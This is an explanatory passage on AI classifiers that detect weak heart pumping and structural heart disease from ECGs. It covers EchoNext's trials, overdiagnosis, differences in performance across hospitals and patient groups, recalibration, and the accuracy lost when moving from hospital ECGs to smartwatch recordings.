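Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person. It differs from a false alarm because the test result is correct. Someone with an ejection fraction of 45% might have lived to old age without symptoms, but after screening they have a heart diagnosis, regular appointments and perhaps drugs with side effects.

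EAGLE can't show how often this happens, but longer follow-up could give a clue. If the usual-care group eventually had as many diagnoses, screening had mainly found the same patients sooner. If not, some of the extra diagnoses may have been unnecessary, although some people in the usual-care group might also have died undiagnosed. Finding patients sooner helps them only if earlier treatment improves their lives.

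Treating every false alarm as early disease would make overdiagnosis much more common. At 2% prevalence, the earlier table gives 1,607 false alarms per 10,000 people. Suppose 10% of these people develop weak pumping within five years, as in the original Mayo study. Scanning them all every year for five years would take about 8,000 scans to find 160 cases, or 50 scans per case. Roughly 1,450 people would be monitored for five years without developing the disease. In people without symptoms, the scans would probably find even fewer cases.

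Doctors have no agreed treatment for people with a positive ECG and a normal scan. The evidence for heart failure drugs comes mainly from patients whose hearts already pumped weakly, so doctors can't assume the drugs would help people whose only abnormality is an ECG score. Bollmann and colleagues say that trials must first establish when to scan these people again and whether to change their treatment. In the meantime, checking blood pressure and other ordinary risks is reasonable, because most of these people would benefit whatever the ECG means.

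Doctors need a trial that enrols people with a positive ECG but a normal scan and randomly assigns them to early treatment, repeat scans or usual care. It would have to be large and last for years, because most participants would never develop weak pumping. Until someone runs it, clinicians have to tell these patients that their scan is normal, that the AI warning may still mean something, and that nobody knows whether treatment would help.

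## Structural heart disease: one classifier across hospitals and groups of people

An ultrasound scan for weak pumping also shows other forms of structural heart disease, including narrowed or leaking valves, thickened walls and fluid around the heart. A classifier that selects people for the scan can therefore screen for all of them at once. Researchers at Columbia University and the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals built EchoNext on this principle. Poterucha, Jing and colleagues described it in *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI* (*Nature*, July 2025).

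### The design of EchoNext

According to AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025), the researchers collected 1,245,273 pairs of ECGs and ultrasound scans from 230,318 adults. They trained the network on 796,816 of these pairs, from 149,819 patients. The tuning and test groups contained 35,780 and 44,719 other patients, with one pair per patient. Some accounts, including NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* (2025), give the full 1.2 million as the number of pairs used for training.

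EchoNext is a convolutional network that reads the 12-lead waveform. NewYork-Presbyterian lists seven other inputs: age, sex, the rates at which the atria and ventricles beat, the PR interval, the width of the QRS complex, and the QT interval (the time the ventricles take to activate and recover) corrected for heart rate. The network gives a score for each condition and another for the combined target. A patient counts as having structural heart disease if the scan shows any of the following:

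- an ejection fraction of 45% or less
- a left ventricular wall at least 1.3 cm thick
- moderate or severe weakness of the right ventricle
- signs of high pressure in the lung arteries
- a moderately or severely narrowed aortic valve, or a leak of that severity through any of the four valves
- a moderate or large amount of fluid around the heart

Combining conditions into one target makes the target more common, which raises the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct). An alarm prompted by a suspected leaking valve is also useful even if the scan finds a weak ventricle instead. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) describes rECHOmmend, an earlier classifier with a similar combined target. With the threshold set to find 90% of cases, 42% of its alarms were correct.

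EchoNext had an AUROC of 0.85 for the combined target in the test group from its home hospitals. It did best on right ventricular weakness (0.91) and weak pumping (0.90), and worst on thickened walls (0.77) and aortic valve leaks (0.78). At outside hospitals, its AUROC for the combined target was between 0.78 and 0.80.

The researchers also compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists over 3,200 ECG reviews. EchoNext was right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the cardiologists on their own and 69% when they could see its result. The cardiologists could have matched EchoNext by copying it, so overruling it lowered their accuracy on balance. The 77% is the share of all ECGs that EchoNext classified correctly, although NewYork-Presbyterian describes it as the share of heart problems identified. AJMC gives a sensitivity of 72.6% and a specificity of 80.7%.

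Cardiologists don't normally try to diagnose structural heart disease from an ECG alone, and Pierre Elias, who led the work on EchoNext, says medical schools teach that it can't be done. Beating cardiologists at this task is therefore less impressive than it sounds. When doctors decide whom to scan, they also consider symptoms, history and physical examination. It would be more useful to compare the patients EchoNext would flag for a scan with those doctors already send.

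### Trials and a silent test

The researchers came closer to that comparison by running EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who were having an ECG and had never had a heart ultrasound. The patients' doctors didn't know EchoNext was running. It flagged about 7,500 people, or 9%. Over the following year, 55% of them had an ultrasound for ordinary medical reasons, and nearly three-quarters of those ultrasounds showed structural heart disease. That was twice the rate among all patients having a first ultrasound.

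NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning the other 45% might have found about 2,000 more cases, if disease was as common among them as among those scanned. It was probably less common, since their doctors had seen no reason for a scan. If none of them had it, about 41% of the alarms would have been correct instead of nearly 75%. Even 41% would be high for a screening test. The hospital's account gives no estimate of how many cases EchoNext missed among the 77,000 people it didn't flag.

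EchoNext flagged about 42% of patients in the later validation study that supported its clearance for sale, compared with 9% in the silent test. The validation patients were sicker, but EchoNext flagged 25% even of those without structural disease. The researchers therefore probably used a higher threshold in the silent test. If so, the three-quarters figure may not apply to the product doctors now use.

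A prospective trial called SAGE is testing EchoNext in emergency departments. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a patient in the trial, a 45-year-old man who became breathless after exposure to wildfire smoke. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext flagged his ECG, a scan showed advanced disease of the heart muscle, and within six months he had a heart transplant. One case can't show how many other patients had unnecessary scans or were falsely reassured. The developers have a financial interest, since Elias founded the company that sells EchoNext and NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in it.

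The Montreal Heart Institute's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Interpretation* describes a single-centre randomised trial. Doctors and other staff see EchoNext scores for some patients but not others, and the researchers hope the scores will shorten the time to diagnosis.

### What a combined score can hide

The validation study covered 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada. All had an ECG and an ultrasound scan within 30 days of each other. The FDA summary gives these results for the combined target and its parts.

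| Condition | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 34.8% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| Weak pumping | 11.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| Weak right ventricle | 3.0% | 76.8% | 82.5% |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 8.9% | 64.1% | 81.1% |
| Leaking valve | 16.4% | 58.2% | 83.9% |
| Aortic stenosis | 4.5% | 54.9% | 80.1% |
| Severe thickening of the left ventricle | 5.9% | 48.2% | 81.3% |

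The stenosis alert missed roughly 2,100 of the about 4,600 patients with moderate or severe aortic stenosis. The combined sensitivity of 73.7% doesn't show this because only 13% of the patients with structural disease had stenosis. A classifier could miss every stenosis case and still reach 73.7% if it found 85% of the other cases.

Some of the 2,100 probably got a general alert for structural disease, and the follow-up scan would have shown the stenosis. EchoNext names a condition only after it has raised the general alert, so the general alert must have caught at least the 54.9% who got a stenosis alert. How many more it caught depends largely on what other conditions they had. The network has two chances to flag a patient with both stenosis and weak pumping, but only one if the heart is otherwise normal. Patients with stenosis alone may also benefit most from early valve treatment.

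Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, found a similar problem when a classifier moved between hospitals. They tested EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public version of EchoNext, on 45,878 patients in the Boston database that the X-ray study used. None of the team had developed the model. They first ran it on its original New York test data and reproduced the published results almost exactly, so any change in Boston came from the new data, not from a mistake in running the model.

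The combined AUROC fell only from 0.820 in New York to 0.790 in Boston, but for aortic stenosis it fell from 0.859 to 0.783. For mitral valve leaks, it was 0.806 in both cities. A hospital that checked only the combined score could miss that the model was much worse at ranking patients for aortic stenosis in Boston.

The most common conditions also dominate the combined target. In Boston, 22.4% of patients had a thickened heart wall and 47.2% had any structural disease, so nearly half of the positive cases included thickening. The model detected thickening worst of all the conditions, with an AUROC of 0.679. Otabor and colleagues attribute this to the ECG's limited sensitivity to mild thickening, and the model did better on more severe thickening. A hospital with fewer patients with mild thickening could get a better combined score from the same model, even if the model detected each condition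 only as well as it did in Boston.

Missing measurements can also make the model look better than it is. When a Boston scan report gave no grade for a valve leak, the researchers followed the developers' rule and counted the patient as free of it. For aortic leaks, the AUROC was 0.730 with that rule but 0.634 among patients whose reports included a grade. Otabor and colleagues think the first figure is too high and the second too low, since doctors tend to grade a leak when they already suspect one.

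### Training on patients whom doctors already suspected

EchoNext was trained on data from people whose doctors had sent them for a heart scan. Structural heart disease is very common in this group. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing ECG models, reports that 51.2% of the recordings in the public EchoNext data came from patients with the disease. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026) reports that only 19.5% of the patients in the public test set were outpatients. Most of the others were emergency department patients or inpatients.

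Training on these patients affects the meaning of the scores. A network trained on scanned patients learns how common disease is among people who have a particular ECG and whom a doctor sent for a scan. It has no direct way to learn how common disease is among everyone with that ECG. The two are related as follows:

odds of disease among those scanned = odds among everyone with that ECG × (share of the ill who are scanned ÷ share of the healthy who are scanned)

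Suppose 5% of people with a certain ECG have structural disease. Doctors scan 60% of those with the disease, because many have symptoms, and 10% of those without it. Out of 1,000 people with this ECG, they scan 30 who have the disease and 95 who don't, so 24% of the people scanned have it. The network learns to associate this ECG with a 24% risk. If a clinic then offers the test to everyone, the network still predicts 24% for people with this ECG, whose true risk is 5%.

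The training data also contain few healthy people. The patients without structural disease were in hospital for other reasons, such as chest pain or a lung infection, so the network mostly learned to distinguish heart disease from other illness. In a healthier population, it may raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases, partly because of the verification bias described in the first section, which testing on more hospital patients can't correct.

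Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, falls as prevalence falls. With the validation study's sensitivity and specificity, it is 62% for the combined target when prevalence is 34.8%, 25% when prevalence is 10%, and 14% when prevalence is 5%. In a similar calculation for leaking valves in the FDA summary, it falls from 42% among the study's patients to 16% at a prevalence of 5%.

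Doctors can already use EchoNext on people unlike those in the study. NewYork-Presbyterian says that clinicians can submit an ECG for free through OpenEvidence, an AI system that answers medical questions. A general practitioner could therefore run it on someone having a routine check-up. According to EchoNext's instructions, its results aren't meant to rule out further investigation, so a negative result shouldn't stop a doctor from ordering a scan for other reasons.

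### Using health records to choose whom to screen

A health system can reduce false alarms by running the classifier only on people who are more likely to be ill. *TARGET-AI* (Oikonomou, Batinica and colleagues, 2026) does this with medical records. One model learned from 118 million coded events, such as diagnoses, in the records of 159,322 people. It summarises each person's history and picks out good candidates for screening. A second model, trained on 754,533 pairs of ECGs and ultrasound scans, then reads images of the candidates' ECGs.

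Compared with screening everyone, using the records reduced false positives by a median of 87.8% across the heart conditions among 5,198 people referred for a first heart scan. The median reduction was 61.7% among 33,518 participants in UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers.

A fall in false positives doesn't by itself show that the selection works. Screening a random eighth of the population would also remove about 88% of false positives, but it would miss seven-eighths of the cases that full screening finds. The UK Biobank result is the stronger of the two, even though false positives fell by less, because Oikonomou and colleagues report that sensitivity was preserved in that group.

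For the hospital group, they report that the F1 score rose by a median of 0.25. This score combines correct alarms with both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 score can rise even when a screening programme misses many more people. Suppose 100 people in a population have a disease, and screening everyone finds 80 of them, with 800 false alarms. The F1 score is 0.16. If using records to choose whom to screen cuts the false alarms to 96 but finds 40 of the people with the disease, the score rises to 0.34, although the number of missed cases has tripled from 20 to 60. A health system therefore can't work out from the F1 score alone how many cases it would miss.

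People with short medical records are the most likely to be missed. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has few recorded diagnoses, so a model that relies on diagnoses may rate them as low risk. They are also more likely to have undiagnosed heart disease. Before using such a system, a clinic should scan a random sample of the people the system does not select. Finding a few cases might take many scans, but without them the clinic could not directly measure what the system misses.

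### Results by age, sex, race and care setting

The FDA summary states that EchoNext met its targets in every group the company examined, including groups defined by age, sex, race and other illnesses. It doesn't give the targets or the results for each group. AJMC reports that the original study found no clinically relevant differences between groups.

Otabor and colleagues published figures for the smaller public model in Boston.

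| Group | Prevalence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 51.4% | 0.778 |
| Women | 42.7% | 0.801 |
| Under 65 | 31.7% | 0.773 |
| 65 to 79 | 50.9% | 0.751 |
| 80 and over | 69.5% | 0.732 |
| White | 48.3% | 0.786 |
| Black | 47.9% | 0.802 |
| Hispanic | 37.9% | 0.778 |
| Asian | 38.4% | 0.806 |
| Outpatients | 36.9% | 0.796 |
| Emergency patients | 44.4% | 0.785 |
| Inpatients and intensive care | 54.3% | 0.773 |

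The differences by race are small, and the model didn't do worse in Black or Asian patients than in white ones. This is reassuring because about 69% of the Boston patients were white, compared with 29% of the patients in the public New York data.

Age made the largest difference. The AUROC was 0.790 for all patients together but lower within each of the three age groups. This is because the overall figure includes comparisons such as an ill 85-year-old with a healthy 40-year-old, which are easy for a model that takes age as an input. Within an age group, age is less informative and the model's predictions depend more on the ECG. The overall AUROC therefore somewhat overstates how well the model would distinguish ill from healthy people of similar age, such as those invited to a screening programme for the over-65s.

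Otabor and colleagues describe their group results as basic checks, not as evidence that the model would be fair in use. They don't give sensitivity and specificity for each group. The racial categories come from administrative records, and race was unknown for 6% of patients.

In 2020, Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues tested how well the original Mayo Clinic classifier detected weak pumping in five racial and ethnic groups (*Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*). The AUROC was at least 0.93 in each group, even though 96% of the training patients were white. However, only 651 of the 52,870 test patients were Black. Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm*, a summary of regulatory documents, reports that in the four-site study of the later product, performance didn't differ significantly by race or sex but varied with age and body mass index.

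### Patients with other illnesses

Existing heart disease seems to affect these classifiers more than race does. Innolitics' *Bunkerhill ECG-EF* describes a different product, which detects weak heart pumping and was tested on 15,994 patient records from five American sites. The product's overall sensitivity and specificity were both about 83%, but performance varied with age and with a history of a heart attack, atrial fibrillation or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The rECHOmmend classifier was also less accurate in patients with heart failure or a pacemaker.

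These illnesses can alter the ECG whether or not the heart pumps weakly. A scar from an old heart attack changes the path of the electrical impulse, and atrial fibrillation removes the normal P wave. The same abnormal tracing may therefore come from a heart with an ejection fraction of 55% or 35%.

Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tried to correct for this by comparing patients with their own past results. They built a classifier for weak pumping with data from one Korean hospital and tested it at another. When a patient returned for a new ECG, the model could use up to three earlier visits. For each visit it received four numbers:

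- the ejection fraction on the scan
- the score that the classifier had given the ECG
- the time since that ECG
- a marker showing whether the data for the visit were missing

If a patient has always had a high score but a normal scan, the model can learn that a high score is less worrying for that person. At the second hospital, the version that uses past results had an AUROC of 0.940 at follow-up visits. The ordinary version had an AUROC of 0.947 at first visits, but the two figures come from different sets of recordings, so they can't be compared to judge which version is better. Lee and colleagues report that using past results significantly improved the AUROC and made performance more even across patients with different illnesses.

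Part of that improvement may come from the previous scan result, which the model also receives, rather than from the ECG. Someone whose ejection fraction was 30% last year probably still has weak pumping. A fair comparison would include a prediction based only on the previous scan. The researchers also trained a version that uses past ECG scores without the scan results, which makes it more useful where ultrasound is scarce. Neither version has earlier results to use at a patient's first screening test, so the method is better suited to following patients with known heart disease than to finding new cases. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes the classifier.

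### Equal AUROC, unequal errors

A classifier can have the same AUROC in two groups and still make very different errors in each at a shared threshold, because the AUROC only measures how well the scores rank ill people above healthy people within a group. Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 in both group A and group B, and the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width. Scores in group B are half a standard deviation higher for ill and healthy people alike, perhaps because people in that group are older and have slightly wider QRS complexes. Each group has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, and the clinic uses the same threshold for both.

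| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cases found | 69 | 84 |
| Cases missed | 31 | 16 |
| False alarms | 218 | 379 |
| Specificity | 76% | 58% |

The classifier misses nearly twice as many ill people in group A as in group B, while healthy people in group B get 74% more false alarms. Comparing the AUROCs would not show either problem. The pulmonary embolism network described earlier may have had a similar problem, since it missed a much larger share of the clots in young women than in young men.

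Even if a classifier had equal sensitivity and specificity across groups, its alarms would be correct less often in groups where disease is less common. In Boston, 31.7% of patients under 65 had structural disease, compared with 69.5% of those aged 80 and over. If a classifier had EchoNext's 73.7% sensitivity and 75.2% specificity in both groups, 58% of its alarms would be correct in the younger group and 87% in the older one. When prevalence differs, an imperfect classifier can't have equal sensitivity, equal specificity and equally reliable alarms. A clinic has to decide which of these matters most, and for a treatable disease it is usually sensitivity, which determines how many cases are missed.

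### Correcting the differences

**Local recalibration** adjusts the scores to match how often disease occurs at a given hospital. EchoNext-Mini's scores for individual conditions need it. In Boston, the model predicted an average risk of 39% for fluid around the heart, which only 0.6% of patients had, and 40% for aortic stenosis, which 5.1% had. Its predicted risks were also far too high on its own New York data, so the error comes from the model, not the move to Boston.

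Otabor and colleagues tested two corrections. Both use the log-odds of a risk p, which is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The simpler one adds a constant:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds + log-odds of the condition's prevalence in the training data

For a condition with a training prevalence of 5%, a predicted risk of 40% becomes 3.4%. This correction needed no local scans, and in Boston it brought the average predicted risk for aortic stenosis to within one percentage point of the true prevalence. The other correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to local scan results. It worked better for conditions whose prevalence differed most between Boston and New York.

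Neither correction changes how patients are ranked by risk, so neither can restore the lost ability to detect aortic stenosis. Recalibrating on the whole hospital also doesn't remove the difference between groups A and B, because it adjusts everyone's scores by the same rule. Local scan results come from patients whom doctors chose to scan. If a hospital recalibrates on these results, its risk estimates will be accurate for referred patients but probably still too high for the general public.

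**Separate thresholds** would give groups A and B the same sensitivity and specificity if the clinic raised group B's threshold by half a standard deviation. Thresholds by age or sex would be fairly easy to use, since every clinic records both, but choosing each threshold reliably requires many cases in each group. The Boston data include 1,486 Asian patients. If 5% of them have aortic stenosis, that is about 75 cases, and a measured sensitivity near 55% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

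Separate thresholds by race are harder to defend. Racial categories in hospital records are often missing or wrong, and they group together people with very different ancestry and health. Two patients with identical ECGs could get different advice only because their recorded race differs. If scores differ because high blood pressure is more common in one group, it makes more sense to use blood pressure instead of race.

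**Broader training data** could improve the ranking itself. AIMLab, a research group at the Technion in Israel, reports that adding varied datasets helps models of physiological signals more than adding recordings from a single source. It also cautions that some datasets contribute less than others and that poor recordings or wrong labels may do harm. Data from ten hospitals can expose a network to different machines and patients, but their main limitation for screening is that they include few people who feel well and have never needed a heart scan. Scanning such people is expensive, and because few of them are ill, researchers would need to scan a great many to find enough cases.

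Another option is to adapt a finished model to its new setting. In *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models*, Do, Do and colleagues (2026) got their best results by further training a general ECG model on unlabelled recordings from the new setting, then updating parts of it with labelled ones. Labelling these recordings still requires local scans.

ECG-Adapt, which Reza Argha and colleagues developed at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia, doesn't need local labels. The model makes predictions for the new recordings and treats them as provisional labels. It repeatedly checks and corrects these labels as it learns, because training on unchecked predictions would reinforce its mistakes. UNSW reports that, in the best case, performance on single-lead ECGs was 8% better than with the original model used unchanged, but doesn't mention a test on structural heart disease.

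Adapting a classifier to a new clinic without labels is limited because the recordings alone can't always show why scores differ between clinics. If scores are higher at the new clinic, the patients may be sicker, or the scores may be too high for equally healthy people. A clinic that assumes the scores are too high may lower them and miss real disease, so it would still need to scan some patients to check whether the adaptation had helped.

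Clinics can't apply most of these remedies to EchoNext. The FDA summary describes a fixed model that marks each condition only as suspected or not, without a score, so clinics can't recalibrate it or adjust its threshold. They could compare its alerts with their own scan results for each group of patients, but only the manufacturer could correct any differences they found.

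## Moving from the hospital ECG to the smartwatch

Nearly all the classifiers described so far read twelve leads from a patient lying still. A smartwatch normally records one lead, and its wearer may be sitting up or moving. A classifier used on a watch therefore has eleven fewer leads, and the remaining lead comes from a different device. Most studies of "wearable" classifiers measure only the effect of losing leads, because they use lead I from stored hospital ECGs instead of watch recordings.

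Using lead I alone seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when detecting weak heart pumping. El-Medany and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Cho and colleagues in which a classifier that used only lead I had an AUROC of 0.874 at its home hospital and 0.929 at another. Changing the device can reduce accuracy considerably more.

### What changes on the wrist

A watch measures nearly the same voltage difference between the arms as lead I of a hospital ECG, but the signal gets from the heart to the classifier differently.

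Hospital electrodes have a conductive gel that keeps contact with the skin steady, while a watch's two small electrodes are dry. Managed Healthcare Executive (2023) lists poor skin contact, movement, muscle contraction and outside electrical interference as sources of noise in wearable recordings. Pressing a finger on the dial for 30 seconds can tense the arm, and tense muscles produce their own electrical signals.

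Patients also usually lie on their backs for a hospital ECG but sit up to use a watch. Sitting up shifts the heart slightly in the chest, which changes the angle between its electrical activity and the lead. In the simplified picture from the section on X-ray findings, where lead I = A cos θ, a shift from 45° to 55° would make a wave 19% shorter with no change in the heart's health.

Every ECG device also filters the signal. A filter that removes the slow drift caused by breathing can distort the T wave, and one that removes muscle noise can round off the QRS spike. These changes matter little for checking the rhythm, but a network trained to detect weak pumping may depend on small details of the wave shapes.

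The sampling rate is easier to deal with. A network is designed for a fixed number of voltage readings per second, often 500. If a device took 300 readings a second and the developer forgot to convert them, the network would process a heart rate of 60 beats a minute as if it were 100. Conversion fixes the timing but can't restore detail the device never recorded.

Finally, smartwatch wearers record their own ECGs without a technician. A technician can see that an electrode is loose and repeat the recording, but a wearer may not know what a good tracing looks like. Someone who wears the watch on the right wrist and touches it with the left hand swaps the two electrodes, which turns the tracing upside down unless the software corrects for it. According to *From clinic to couch (2026)*, ECGs that patients record at home for remote monitoring use a limited number of leads in non-standard positions.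 El-Medany and colleagues report that owners of wearables in the United States tend to be younger, richer and better educated than other people, so they are not much like the hospital patients who supplied the training data.

### The same heart on two devices

Measurements from the same person can differ between a hospital ECG and a smartwatch. *QTc measurement using Apple Watch electrocardiogram in congenital long QT syndrome* compared recordings from both devices in 99 people with an inherited disorder of the heart's electrical recovery. In lead I, the QT interval corrected for heart rate averaged 445 milliseconds on the hospital ECG and 467 on the watch. Investigators measured the intervals themselves rather than using the watch's software. EchoNext uses this interval as one of its inputs, so a similar classifier for watches could receive misleading values even from a clean recording.

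Subtracting the 22 milliseconds from every watch measurement would not reliably correct it, because for most individuals the difference lay anywhere between 53 milliseconds longer on the watch and 10 milliseconds shorter. Errors in the width of the QRS complex can also differ between devices. In *Multi-Tier Validation of a Single-Lead Wearable ECG Signal-Processing Pipeline*, the software for one wearable measured it as 7 milliseconds too wide on average. The paper cites an earlier comparison in 43 healthy volunteers, in which the Apple Watch measured it as 7 milliseconds narrower on average than a hospital ECG did. A correction worked out for one device could therefore make the measurements from another worse.

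Even paired recordings don't isolate the effect of the device. *Paired clinical 12 lead and apple watch electrocardiogram data repository* describes pairs collected from survivors of childhood cancer. After the hospital ECG, staff removed the electrodes, asked the patient to sit upright and fitted a watch. The second recording came an average of 42 minutes after the first. Any difference between the two could come from the watch, the change of posture or the passage of time. This hardly matters when testing a finished product, since real wearers also sit up, but it makes it harder for developers to know what to fix.

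### How much accuracy the device costs

*Bridging the gap from clinical to home ECG* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) measured the effect on classifiers directly. According to El-Medany and colleagues, the Taiwanese team trained networks on lead I from hospital ECGs, then tested them on ECGs from another hospital and from two home devices, the Apple Watch and the QOCA ECG102D, a single-lead recorder.

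Using the network at another hospital lowered its AUROC by less than 0.03, but using it on home devices lowered it much more. For low ejection fraction, the AUROC fell from about 0.88 on hospital ECGs to 0.82 on the Apple Watch and 0.75 on the QOCA device. Many papers count testing at a second hospital as external validation, but that alone would not have revealed most of this drop.

The team then fine-tuned the network for each device by continuing its training on recordings from that device. The AUROC rose to 0.85 on the Apple Watch and 0.86 on the QOCA device.

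The table below shows what these figures could mean for patients. It assumes that 2% of those tested have weak pumping, that the scores of people with and without it follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the developer resets the threshold for each device so that 80% of people without weak pumping test negative.

| Recording | AUROC | Cases missed per 100 | Share of alarms that are correct |
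|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital lead I | 0.88 | 21 | 7.5% |
| Apple Watch, original network | 0.82 | 33 | 6.4% |
| Apple Watch, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 27 | 7.0% |
| QOCA, original network | 0.75 | 46 | 5.3% |
| QOCA, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 25 | 7.1% |

Under these assumptions, the original network misses more than twice as many cases on the QOCA device as on the hospital machine. The share of correct alarms changes much less because, in every row, most alarms come from healthy people. A company that followed up only the people its device flagged might not notice that the device was missing nearly half of cases.

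The losses could be larger than those in the table. If the developer kept the threshold chosen on hospital ECGs, and the watch shifted everyone's scores up or down, the number of misses and false alarms would also change.

Fine-tuning recovered about half of the loss on the Apple Watch and most of it on the QOCA device. One possible reason is that a network can learn to allow for a consistent distortion, such as an unusual filter, but can't recover details hidden by random noise. If so, the QOCA device's recordings may differ from hospital ones more consistently than the Apple Watch's do, though the AUROCs alone can't confirm this. Differences between the patients may also have caused some of the original loss, since mild disease is harder to detect on any device. Fine-tuning adapts a network to new patients as well as new hardware.

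Lin's group has planned a larger trial, HOME-ECG. According to FindATrial's *Home-based heart check using single-lead ECG*, it aimed to recruit 5,000 adults at five Taiwanese hospitals between March and June 2026 and compare their Apple Watch or QOCA recordings with an ultrasound scan done within 30 days. The trial excludes anyone who had a scan in the 90 days before the recording, as listed in Decentrialz's *Home-based Outpatient Multicenter Evaluation Using Electrocardiogram (HOME-ECG)*. This should keep out many patients already under close investigation. But participants still need a scan afterwards, so weak pumping will probably be more common among them than among watch owners in general.

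Some conditions are less sensitive to the change of device. El-Medany and colleagues describe a network that Sangha and colleagues trained on lead I from more than three million hospital ECGs and then tested on 24,808 recordings from the KardiaMobile, a handheld device. Its AUROC was 0.94 for a mild delay in conduction between the atria and ventricles, and 0.95 for early extra beats from the ventricles. Cardiologists can see both on the tracing, and their readings of the same recordings served as the reference test. Signs of weak pumping are too faint for a doctor to read reliably, so noise and filtering may hide them more easily.

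### Two Korean comparisons

In a South Korean study, *Mismatch between lead I from the 12-Lead ECG and smartwatch ECG*, Jang and Lee (2025) used about 151,000 lead I recordings from hospital machines to train a network to detect weak pumping of the heart. They tested it on 2,441 watch recordings, each made within 24 hours of a hospital ECG from the same patient. This pairing largely rules out differences between patients as an explanation for any difference in the network's performance on hospital and watch recordings.

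The researchers tracked the network's performance throughout training. On hospital ECGs, improvement in the training group correlated strongly with improvement in the test group (at least 0.89). For watch recordings, the correlation was only 0.69 on the Galaxy Watch and 0.54 on the Apple Watch, and performance fluctuated much more from one round of training to the next.

Developers usually keep the version of a network that does best on the tuning group. If that group contains only hospital ECGs, they may pass over an earlier version that worked better on a watch. Adding even a modest number of watch recordings to the tuning group could prevent this.

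A low correlation during training doesn't necessarily mean low accuracy at the end, though. A later paper, *Training Trajectories Reveal Cross-Modality Generalization Gaps in 12-Lead–Trained AI-ECG* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the finished network separated people with and without the condition about equally well on both kinds of recording, although its progress during training had differed substantially between the two.

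This result is more encouraging than the one from Taiwan. The two groups used different networks and different patients, and the loss may also depend on how carefully people make the recordings. Until researchers test several networks on the same watch recordings, a developer can't assume a new product will behave like the Korean network rather than the Taiwanese one.

### Training a network to tolerate noise

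Researchers at Yale University tried to prepare a network for watch recordings without having many of them. In a study that Managed Healthcare Executive covered in 2023, they used 385,601 ECGs from 116,210 patients to train two networks to detect weak heart pumping from a single lead. They trained one on the original recordings and the other on recordings with added random noise in four frequency ranges, each imitating a real source of interference. Because the noise varied while the diagnosis stayed the same, the second network had to learn features that remained detectable despite the noise.

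On clean ECGs, both networks had an AUROC of 0.90. When the researchers added heavy noise to the test recordings, the ordinary network fell to 0.72 and the noise-trained one only to 0.87. Training with noise therefore prevented most of the loss on noisy recordings without reducing performance on clean ones. But the test recordings were hospital ECGs with noise added by computer, so the experiment didn't include the effects of a watch's filters or a sitting patient.

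The group then extended the approach to structural heart disease. *Development and multinational validation of an ensemble deep learning algorithm* (Aminorroaya, Ribeiro and Oikonomou, 2025) describes ADAPT-HEART, a network trained to detect weak pumping, diseased valves on the left side of the heart and severe thickening of the left ventricle as a single combined target. Its AUROC was 0.879 in the Yale test group, between 0.852 and 0.891 at four community hospitals, and 0.859 in a Brazilian study that recruited from the general population. The Brazilian result suggests that the network can do more than tell one kind of hospital patient from another.

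A test on real watches followed in November 2025. HealthDay's *AI powered smartwatch can detect heart disease* reports that 600 adults each recorded a 30-second ECG on an Apple Watch, and the AI was "88% accurate" at distinguishing people with structural disease from those without it. That figure is almost certainly an AUROC of 0.88. According to Cardiac Rhythm News' *AI helps smartwatch ECG sensors to detect structural heart disease*, only about 5% of the participants had structural disease, so labeling everyone free of it would have been about 95% accurate.

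The AI's sensitivity was 86%, meaning it found roughly 26 of about 30 cases. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 69% to 96%. Among the roughly 570 people without disease, a specificity of 90% would mean 57 false alarms and a specificity of 80% would mean 114, both well above the 26 correct alarms. The researchers named false positives and the small number of cases as limitations.

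The network's measured performance barely dropped on the watch, but this is only weak evidence that training with noise works. There were so few cases that chance could have hidden a drop as large as the 0.06 that Lin's team found on the Apple Watch. A direct test would compare an ordinary network with a noise-trained one on the same watch recordings.

The Yale group has also worked on the shortage of watch recordings that come with an ultrasound scan. In *Wearable-Echo-FM*, Oikonomou, Aminorroaya and Khera (2026) first used 194,551 pairs of lead I recordings and written ultrasound reports to train a network to match each recording with the same patient's report. The network then needed far fewer labelled examples to learn a particular task. With about 1,000 labelled ECGs, it detected weak pumping with an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.548 for a network without the earlier training. With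 the full training set of up to 250,000 ECGs, the gap almost disappeared (0.894 against 0.884).

This could make fine-tuning for individual devices much more practical, because it is realistic to collect 1,000 watch recordings with scans but not 250,000. However, the 1,000 labelled ECGs in the experiment came from hospital machines, so nobody knows yet whether 1,000 watch recordings would be enough. In *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG* (Brown, 2026), Elianna Knight, the study's lead author, says in an interview that lead I is "supposed to be the most similar to wearables". Brown adds that lead I is still a proxy and that the study didn't use consumer watches.

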